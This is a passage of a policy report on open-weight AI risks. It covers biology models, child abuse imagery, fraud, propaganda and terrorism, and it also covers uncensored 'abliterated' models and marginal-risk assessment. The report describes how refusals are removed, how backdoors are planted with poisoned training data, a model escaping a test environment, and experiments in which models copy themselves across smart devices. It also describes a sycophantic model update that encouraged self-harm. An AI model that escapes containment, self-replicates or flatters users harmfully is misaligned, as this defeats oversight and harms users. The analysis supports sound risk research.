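RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disagrees. Its researchers held long conversations with three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged their guidance on recovering a live virus accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user to a weapon. Their work shows that people could get correct instructions from a downloadable model, but not that a beginner could have followed them, which most of the students failed to do.

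### Models trained on genes and proteins

Like chat models, biological design models are a concern. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict the effect of a mutation or design a new protein. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that chat models are usually said to "raise the floor" by helping beginners do what experts already can, while design models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts make something worse than nature has.

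Evo 2 is one of the largest open-weight design models. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, because they did not want an openly shared model to help anyone design dangerous human viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral sequences and pathogens on the US government's control list out of the training data for its open version.

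This precaution suits open weights better than refusals do, because a user can't unlock knowledge that a model never learned. At first it seemed to work. Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks with these viruses, and when its developers tried to make it produce dangerous viral proteins, the results were "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog.

But a user can train the model on the data that was left out. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses. It quickly became good at predicting the sequences of close relatives that were not in the new training data, but improved much less or not at all on more distant relatives. They also found that Evo 2 contained some relevant information before fine-tuning, despite the exclusion.

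Righetti and colleagues then tested whether this takes an expert. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated an earlier version of the experiment in a weekend. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work and never refused. The open model got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was smaller and not statistically significant. So a closed model with safeguards helped undo the protection on an open one, although an AI engineer has more relevant skills than a typical beginner.

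Righetti and colleagues consider the present danger from Evo 2 low even after such changes, because other public models already do better on the relevant tasks. Designing a working virus is also much harder than predicting a sequence. *From prompts to genomes* notes that scientists have used such models to create viable viruses that infect bacteria, but a plausible genome sequence often won't work inside a living cell. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) adds that these models still struggle to predict how mutations affect viruses.

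The developers of Protein Set Transformer instead chose to train it on viruses, because they wanted to study them. They judged the risk low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans. Most developers do not seem to check for risks. Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases came with safety tests.

Withholding a design model's weights may achieve less than withholding a chat model's, because a small team can often build its own design model. Three MIT graduate students took four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model. The training data are harder to replace. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training the earlier AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million, while assembling the public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion. They therefore want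 to restrict access to the most dangerous new virus data, whoever trains the model.

### Does the attacker have the advantage?

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worried that a capable model could make a biological attack quick to prepare, while defence takes years. His best-case example of defence was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's emergency programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

The second half of this argument is sound. Gopal and colleagues point out that new variants of the Covid-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and a downloaded model does little to speed up most of that.

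The first half has much less support. In the laboratory trial, about one in twenty beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with the materials supplied, and AI made no clear difference. Stronger models or better robots could change this, and experts may already be faster with AI. So far, no public experiment has shown that a model makes the physical work quick.

Defenders can also act before an outbreak. At that stage, the odds are in some ways the reverse of those in hacking, because the attacker has to get every step right, so a defender needs to block only one. Righetti and colleagues recommend that governments require DNA companies to screen their orders. Screening works just as well against someone with a private model, because that person still has to buy the DNA. AI can also help companies recognise new designs that current systems miss, and the disguise task in *ABC-Bench*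 suggests they will need that help.

So the attacker's advantage is large once a contagious virus is spreading, and much less certain before that. This is also why a short delay is worth less in biology than in hacking. AISI argues that safeguards on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. Its report puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. That could be enough time to improve DNA screening, but not to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

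## Which harms from freely available models have been recorded?

The best-documented harm from published weights is sexual pictures of children, which people have repeatedly made with open-weight image generators. The evidence on fraud, propaganda and terrorism is thinner, and much of it involves closed models. There are no recorded AI-assisted biological attacks.

### Sexual images of children

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written description. Anyone with a good home computer could run it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open-source diffusion models a "significant step-change", because people without technical expertise could now also use AI to make such material.

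The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gets it taken down, has monitored AI since early 2023. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice" for offenders. Offenders can run a private copy that refuses no requests, keep their use of it hidden, and fine-tune it on illegal images.

They often do this with LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a model draws without changing its original weights. People can make LoRAs on ordinary home computers and trade them easily. In December 2025 IWF found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, reachable only with special software. Some imitated known abuse victims, child actors or influencers. IWF has documented one set of LoRAs that imitates a woman, now in her 20s, whom it calls Olivia. Her abuse ended when she was eight,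 but strangers can still generate new pictures of it.

### What the counts measure

In its early studies, IWF collected every AI-generated image that users posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its annual figures instead cover what analysts find through public reports and their own searches.

| Period | Where IWF looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One forum, 30 days | 20,254 AI images posted, 2,978 of them confirmed illegal |
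| March–April 2024 | The same forum, 30 days | 13,906 posted, 3,512 confirmed illegal |
| 2024 | Reports and searches | About 7,000 illegal images and videos, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | Reports and searches | 8,029 illegal images and videos, including 3,443 videos |
| January–June 2026 | Reports and searches | 6,310 illegal images, videos not counted |

IWF assessed only about 11,100 of the 20,000 images in the first row, and 27% of that selection were illegal. Most of the rest were not illegal under British law, though in 2024 IWF judged that many of the legal pictures of children were still sexually exploitative. People often misread this row, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that 27% of all 20,000 images were illegal.

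*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 40% more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it found 4,512. The 2026 rate is therefore almost three times that of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF found about 7,000 in 2024, and the 2026 rate is nearly twice that.

The number of still images probably fell in 2025 because offenders switched to video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that developers released several open-source video models that year and that offenders began using them immediately. It bases its account of the switch on analysts' observations, not measurements. It also warns that its totals depend partly on where analysts search. The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is therefore not an exact growth rate, though it is too large to dismiss. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into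 the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of illegal videos that were not AI-generated.

All these numbers are probably too low. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata (the technical information stored in a file) shows this, and they often cannot tell by looking. They also cannot see what people keep on their own computers or send through encrypted networks. However, AI still accounts for a small share of the abuse material IWF handles. In 2023, only 220 of its 392,660 reports contained any AI-generated content, legal or illegal.

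### How investigators know which model made a picture

Some image software writes the name of the model, and even the user's full request, into the image file. IWF's *AI CSAM Report Update* (2024) describes a search for this information in 12,148 different images from the forum. Only 1,675 had useful metadata, and 1,290 of these showed which main model had made them. At least 897 came from models that anyone could download. The other 393 may have come from models fine-tuned on abuse material.

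There is direct evidence that a public model was used for only about 7% of the images. IWF attributes the missing metadata to open-source models, whose users usually remove it. That is plausible, but missing metadata doesn't prove where an image came from. The images with metadata are not a representative sample either, because IWF thinks they came from the same few people.

Offenders' conversations with each other are better evidence. They share tutorials and custom models for open-weight systems, which would be useless with a closed service. IWF has also seen them warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, which might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban users who try such services. Casper and colleagues agree that modified open-weight models are the most common tools for this purpose, but their finding is not fully independent because it relies partly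 on IWF's work.

Closed services have this problem too. TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images* reports that in 2023 offenders were already sharing ways to get around restrictions on requests. In 2025 the IWF found illegal images on companion sites, where users chat with simulated characters. Members of the public had reached some of these sites through social media advertisements. Such a site may run on published weights, because its operator can download a model like anyone else.

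There is some evidence that a developer's precautions matter. According to TechInformed, forum users complained that sexual images were harder to make with a newer version of Stable Diffusion. But the older versions remained available, and in spring 2024 about two-thirds of the custom models forum users shared were for those versions.

### Sexual images of adults and classmates

People also use the same technique against adults. A 2025 study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and users had downloaded the files nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The link to open weights is certain because the files are add-ons to published models. However, the number of downloads doesn't measure how many pictures people made, and some of those pictures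 may not have been sexual.

"Nudifying" websites and apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Users don't have to download anything, and they avoid the main obstacles to using an open-weight model, which are the need for technical skill and a suitable computer. Operators rarely say which model they use, so investigators usually cannot tell how many of these services depend on published weights.

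The victims are often children, and so are many of the people responsible. According to the IWF, a wave of fake sexual images in South Korea in 2024 affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested. From a study in 11 countries, UNICEF and two partner organisations estimated that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual fakes within a year. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to the Report Remove service. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) reports that the service has received 420 reports so far in 2026 of images that children believed to be fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

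A closed model can cause this harm on a large scale if its owner allows it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's hosted model, to undress women in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Researchers could make this estimate because Grok posted its pictures publicly. xAI restricted the feature after governments objected.

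### Fraud and cloned voices

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon withheld voice models in 2023 and 2024, but people could still imitate voices with other tools. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. A political consultant had paid a magician to make the recording with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service. The security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account, and the US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million.

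Labs had warned about this kind of impersonation, and this example came from a closed service. The company could act only afterwards, but investigators could look for an account, a customer and a known program.

Criminal fraud is usually harder to trace. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with imitations of senior colleagues. Public accounts did not establish which software the criminals used. Most voice fraud leaves even less evidence, because victims seldom have a recording of the call. Total losses to voice fraud would therefore not show how much open weights contributed.

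Watermarks in the audio could help investigators identify the output of some tools. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the provider of a closed model can add a hidden watermark to everything the model generates. Someone who runs a private copy of a model can leave the watermark out or train the model to stop producing it. As closed services adopt watermarks, investigators will get better at identifying their output, and a larger share of the unidentified audio will come from open-weight models.

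IWF analysts have also seen synthetic child abuse videos with what appears to be a cloned voice on the soundtrack, though these are still much less common than silent ones.

### Propaganda

In 2019 OpenAI worried mainly about machine-written deception, which governments and their contractors have since tried. In May 2024 OpenAI reported stopping five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write or translate comments and articles. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience through OpenAI's services.

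At least one propaganda operation has moved to open weights. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers and propaganda, reported in September 2025 that a Russian network of fake news sites called CopyCop was running its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 with the refusals removed. In 2024, the company had noticed that the network's articles sometimes still contained the instructions given to an AI model.

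CopyCop confirms the fear that propagandists could use published weights without any AI company being able to close their accounts. The network set up hundreds of websites, but the quantity of text is a poor measure of harm, because a website can publish thousands of articles that hardly anybody reads. Labs correctly predicted that automated propaganda would be cheap, but the recorded cases do not show that it has changed what many people believe. Such a change would be hard to measure even with complete access to the operators' computers.

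### Extremists and terrorists

In 2019, researchers showed that GPT-2 could learn to imitate extremist writing. The more urgent concern now is that models will help someone plan an attack. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published the first results of a test for this. It sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

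About a third of the answers gave more help than an ordinary web search would have. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. They refused about four in five questions about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of requests on less obvious subjects, such as how to avoid detection.

Models complied with 17% of requests when users said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42% of the same requests when users claimed to be doing research. A terrorist can easily claim to be a researcher, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how well these refusals would work in practice.

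Open and closed models overlapped in safety. The safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with MiniMax, a Chinese open-weight model, close behind. The important difference is that users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. The test included two open-weight models that other people had already modified in this way. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them.

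This test probably understates what a persistent user could get from the ordinary models, since each request was a single message with no second attempt. It covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and four models are too few to represent closed systems in general. It also measured only how models respond to requests, so it doesn't show what terrorists have done with them.

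By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's list of incidents contained more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone had used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 different tools, so the list is not a count of misuse of open-weight models. The death toll also doesn't measure what AI contributed, because an attacker who asked a chatbot for advice might have killed the same people without it.

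Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much, because terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and AI may only help them do familiar things faster. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but thinks open weights could make a large difference, because a model without refusals on a private computer is also cheap and simple, and nobody monitors its use. This forecast gives good reason to expect more such cases, but it isn't a record of them.

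### Why closed models appear so often in the record

A company that hosts a model can count the misuse it finds, as OpenAI did with influence operations in 2024, but no one can compile equivalent figures for private copies of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this, even though their framework comes partly from Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

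Investigators need other evidence to learn that someone misused a private copy. This may be a label in a file, a conversation on a forum, an instruction left in an article or, as in the hacking cases of autumn 2026, a computer that the attacker failed to secure. People who leave no such evidence don't appear in the record.

The bias is strongest for text and voices, where much of the evidence comes from companies that examined their own services. If these companies report ten influence operations and outside researchers find one that used open weights, the ratio mostly reflects who was able to look for misuse. Companies also choose what to publish, so even the record for closed models is incomplete.

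For child abuse images, the Internet Watch Foundation's finding about open-source models is more convincing than a comparison of companies' reports would be, because the IWF starts from pictures and forums and would notice if offenders there preferred a closed service. But offenders who distrust cloud services may be more common on dark web forums than elsewhere, and teenagers who use a nudifying app on a classmate are unlikely to post there.

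An unmonitored copy of a model might be used to write propaganda or to summarise tax records, and the download does not show which. This lack of evidence does not justify assuming that hidden misuse is enormous.

### How the predictions turned out

| What labs feared | What people have recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faked or harmful pictures | Thousands of illegal images of children each year in IWF's counts alone, mostly from open-weight models as far as investigators can tell; sexual fakes of adults from open and closed models | Borne out |
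| Imitation of real people's voices | Election calls and fraud, with a closed service behind the best-documented case | Borne out, but the part played by open weights is unknown |
| Mass-produced propaganda | Operations on both open and closed models, with little sign of a large audience | The attempts were borne out, but not a large effect on the public |
| Automated spam and phishing | Use of AI, but seldom the name of the model | Cannot be judged for open weights |
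| Radicalisation and extremist use | More than 30 plots or attacks with some use of AI | Happens, but the effect of open weights cannot be judged |

Labs predicted the general kinds of misuse better than they predicted which kinds would matter most. When OpenAI and Google held back image generators in 2022, their public explanations focused on deception and stereotypes. But the clearest harm from open image models has been sexual abuse, which doesn't depend on deception. A fake sexual image of a child can hurt her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

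This also explains why the harm appeared so soon. A propagandist has to persuade people and a fraudster has to get past a suspicious employee or a bank, but someone who makes an abusive image for himself has what he wanted as soon as it is generated. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate only has to send the image to a few people.

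## What follows when a published model cannot be corrected or recalled?

Fraud, hacking and fake nudes are harms that people choose to cause with a model. Labs also have a more general objection to publishing weights, because the developer cannot take them back. Losing control is not harmful by itself, but it becomes harmful when someone discovers a serious fault after release, or when a use appears that the developer would have stopped.

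### A flaw found after release

Suppose researchers discover that a popular model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one. If the model is hosted, the developer can replace it with a repaired version for every user.

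The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version and a warning, but each user then has to hear about the problem, download the new weights, repeat any fine-tuning and retest the result. The developer usually has no complete list of users to notify, and many of them will be running altered versions of the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads were of models made by altering an already altered model. A fault in the original can carry over into these versions and reach people who have never heard of the original developer.

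Altering a model can also introduce new faults. *Beyond the Binary* describes research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

Some users will refuse to switch to a corrected model. When a newer version of Stable Diffusion made sexual images harder to produce, offenders kept using older versions.

### Counting the modified versions

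Many people modify models to remove their safeguards. In a common method called abliteration, a program finds the pattern of internal activity that a model's refusals depend on and edits the weights to suppress it, without further training. This took some knowledge of how language models work inside until late 2025, when a free program called Heretic reduced it to a single command.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models, plus 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made to run on ordinary computers. Not counting copies, about 89 new models appeared each month before Heretic's release and about 338 afterwards. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its work by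 hand, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise.

Other counts differ because they define the category differently:

- Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.
- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories (pages that each hold one or more models) by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", which will have caught some models with their safeguards intact.
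- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 "uncensored" models. They inferred this from each model's ancestry and training data, then tested 84 at random and found that all of them were indeed uncensored.

The modifications make models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of such requests on average, while unmodified models complied with 19.2%. Small modified models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones.

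It is much harder to say how many people use them. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each. One of these, with over 19 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a basic model that the French company Mistral published without safeguards, so its downloads don't measure how popular safeguard removal is. Sokhansanj also points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Someone who starts a new rented server every day may download the same model each time.

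10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. An AI classifier labeled a quarter of the programs explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other three quarters could be used for good or bad purposes.

Copies also make these models hard to remove. The account Triangle104 had published 936 of the compressed copies, and both the account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere but gives no count. This is plausible, since Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms. Still, three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies, so a host that acted against a few prolific accounts could make uncensored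 models less convenient to find, at least until other accounts started making the copies.

### Licences, and who answers for harm

Developers increasingly attach acceptable-use terms to their weights. To enforce them, a developer has to learn of a breach, find out who is responsible and bring a case in a country whose courts will hear it. Even if the developer wins, copies of the weights remain in circulation.

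Public breaches of model licences are fairly common. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, with services ranging from erotic role-play to writing malicious code. The sites used 98 open models, at least a quarter of them in breach of their licences. These sites advertised themselves in directories of AI tools, whereas a developer is far less likely to notice a breach on a private computer.

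Casper and colleagues note that accountability is harder to establish when a model passes through many hands. 10a Labs traced one example, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. Mistral trained the original model. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid a developer known for uncensored models to produce a version that would rarely refuse requests. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of that version. On GitHub, 77 projects use either this model or Venice's paid service, and at least one imitates WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

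If somebody commits fraud with a copy of a published model, that person is responsible but may be impossible to identify. Mistral can say that others removed its safeguards, whoever modified the model can say that they only supplied a general tool, and the host can say that it only stored a file. Each excuse has some merit, so a victim could struggle to hold any of them to account. With a closed model, one company usually trained the model, set its safeguards and served the answer.

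The sites that host modified models are easier to find than the people who modify them. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts against uncensored models only when users report them. Hugging Face also runs some models itself, in small web applications called Spaces, where it could filter requests as any hosted service can. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards there against sexual images made without the subject's consent.

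In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants governments to ban models that fail safety tests and to enforce the ban through hosts and cloud companies. He compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. A ban would probably keep most businesses and casual users away from a model, and it would also affect criminals who need rented hardware to run the largest models. But MacCarthy is wrong to suggest that everyone must go through a large platform, because people can share smaller models privately and run them at home. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach hosts abroad, and proposes cooperation with China.

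### Military use

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the army had no permission. *Beyond the Binary* cites the case to show how little a licence can enforce. A few days later Meta gave American defence agencies and contractors permission to use Llama, which mattered to them because they generally obey licences.

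Open weights, unlike a hosted model, gave the Chinese researchers a trained model for free and let them fine-tune it on military material without showing that material to an American company. Meta also couldn't cut off their access, as it could have done with a hosted model by closing their account.

It is much less clear that the army gained anything important. The researchers described ChatBIT in a paper, which is not evidence that soldiers ever used it. The version of Llama they chose had only 13 billion parameters and was already behind the best models. Chinese companies now publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so the army hardly needs an American one. Amodei's worst case, a Chinese model trained in secret for the army, involves no published weights. Published weights would matter more to an army if its country had no strong AI developer and foreign companies refused to serve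 it.

### A model that spreads by itself

A model may also do harm that no user asked for. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment, as closed models have done, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A developer can shut down a hosted model that misbehaves, but once the weights are public, everyone who runs a copy has to shut it down separately.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned of a case in which nobody would be willing or able to correct or recall a published model. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, wrote that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Such a model would be a kind of worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. An ordinary worm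 can do only what its author planned for, but a model could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. It could carry its weights along or download them again from a public model library, whereas a closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

The warning rests on several experiments:

- The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.
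- A model with 9 billion parameters managed to get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
- Z.ai's GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices on a small simulated network in four of five trials.

The last result is the most striking, but the researchers had made the break-in easy. Saxton (2026) explains in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they left a port on each device open without a password, and that they regard the result as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 is also larger than the models that might run on such devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when completing the whole sequence. So no model in these tests was both small enough and skilled enough, and Zhou and Freeman say that a full "rogue replicator" does not yet exist.

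They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if progress continues at the same rate. This is an extrapolation, but closed models have improved quickly at similar tasks. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year in another study of self-replication.

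A worm that used a small AI model to copy itself onto smart devices would be slow and fairly weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. A criminal network called Kimwolf once infected over two million devices, mostly television boxes, but together that many would have only about as much computing power as 40 NVIDIA H100 chips, or five typical AI servers. Internet providers could also notice large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and disconnect the affected customers. The main difficulty would be removing the worm completely, because it would have no central computer to switch off.

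That week Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's business outside the United States, called open models riskier by definition, according to IT之家's *Anthropic国际业务负责人普兰森：开放式AI模型比我们的模型风险更高* (2026). The experiments support a narrower claim, because they concern small models, which many companies already publish. Keeping a frontier model's weights private would therefore do little to prevent this kind of worm. Securing devices better and testing small models before release would do more.

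### Copies that nobody can take away

The developer's power to change a model for everyone can also cause harm. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm was an update that OpenAI sent to users without asking them. Someone running a private copy of an older model would not have been affected.

Scientists have reason to want a model that stays the same, because other researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after its developer changes or retires it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists reproducibility among the main benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of that research also helps developers of closed models.

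Businesses and governments worry more about losing access. When the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers who relied on them had to find alternatives. Such an order could not have disabled an open-weight model on a company's own machines abroad. IT之家 reports that supporters of open weights value this kind of national control and the lower price.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, goes further. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that a very small group of companies now decides what AI may say, and that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. This is a serious objection to leaving all advanced AI in the hands of a few developers, but a weaker argument for removing every refusal, since a user can be independent of those companies while running an open-weight model as it was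 published. Still, some people have good reasons to remove refusals. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and the police may want to simulate a terrorist plot.

People who run a model independently of its developer also have to maintain it themselves. A hospital with technical staff can follow reports of flaws, test a repaired version and install it when convenient, but someone who downloaded a compressed copy of a modified model from a stranger may never learn that it needs repair.

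## How much do open weights add to risks that exist without them?

People faked nudes with Photoshop and broke into networks with free hacking tools long before anyone published a powerful model. A decision about publishing weights should therefore consider the marginal risk, which is the risk that publication adds to what people can already do with other tools, including closed models. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that openness should be judged this way. There is much less agreement on what to compare a new model with, and the estimate of marginal risk often depends on that choice.

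### Six steps for estimating the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for making the comparison, which they based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The group included academics from Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish, host or promote open models. Their method has six steps:

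1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that would be, since a lone hacker has different means from a state.
2. **Existing risk.** Work out how much of this harm people can do without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse images.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Look for signs that open-weight models let people do something new, or get past defences that used to work.
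5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how defenders could respond, including with the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, for example how fast models will improve.

The second and third steps rule out many alarming examples. A model adds little risk if it repeats what is on Wikipedia or writes fraudulent emails that spam filters would catch anyway. But a model can make an existing harm worse by greatly increasing its volume. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child abuse images, which could overwhelm the police.

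"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its six steps for assessing the risk added by open weights to seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. One of the six was the 2023 experiment in which people posing as terrorists questioned Llama 2. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show that publishing the weights increased it.

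### Finding software flaws and faking nudes

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two cases themselves and found little added risk in the first, the automated search for software flaws. Hackers of all kinds already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether an attack works. Defenders ran the same tools on their own software, protected it in several layers so that one flaw would not be enough to let an attacker in, and paid outsiders to report problems.

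In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, because developers who monitor a hosted model can't easily tell attackers from customers looking for flaws for legitimate reasons. Defenders had begun to benefit from language models, which Google was using to explain what malicious files do and researchers had used to extend a popular fuzzer.

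This verdict depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and using them, and on stronger models not upsetting the balance between attack and defence. By autumn 2026, however, security companies had documented attacks that used open-weight models, and AISI had tested an open-weight model that could take over small simulated networks on its own. The 2024 analysis may have been right at the time, but "no evidence" is no longer a fair answer to the fourth step. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's training data, tools or abilities change materially, because an earlier assessment may no longer hold.

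In the second case, sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk. The existing risk was high. By 2020 a Telegram bot had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media companies could remove such images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms.

Open-weight image generators still added to the harm. People could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, others could use it without any skill. A company could block such requests to its closed generator, but users could easily get around the restrictions on an open one. There were also documented victims. Some of these models ran on an iPhone, so Kapoor and colleagues saw no realistic way to stop their spread. They thought it more feasible to act against websites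 that distribute the images or the models tailored to make them.

Fake nudes and the exploitation of software flaws both existed before open weights, but the added risk was clearer for fake nudes. Open weights gave unskilled people a new ability to make them, a closed model's safeguards could have prevented this, and victims could not use the same technology to defend themselves. In 2024, none of these points was clearly true of exploiting software flaws.

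The method isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it doesn't compare the risks with the benefits. It also misses harms that nobody has thought of. Few people have applied it fully, and Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

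### The US government's conclusion in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of open weights. The result, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments and used a strict definition. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all three of these conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed models.
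- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already public.

The last condition is there because nobody can recall published weights. A restriction works best on unreleased models, so NTIA wanted to know what risk those models would add.

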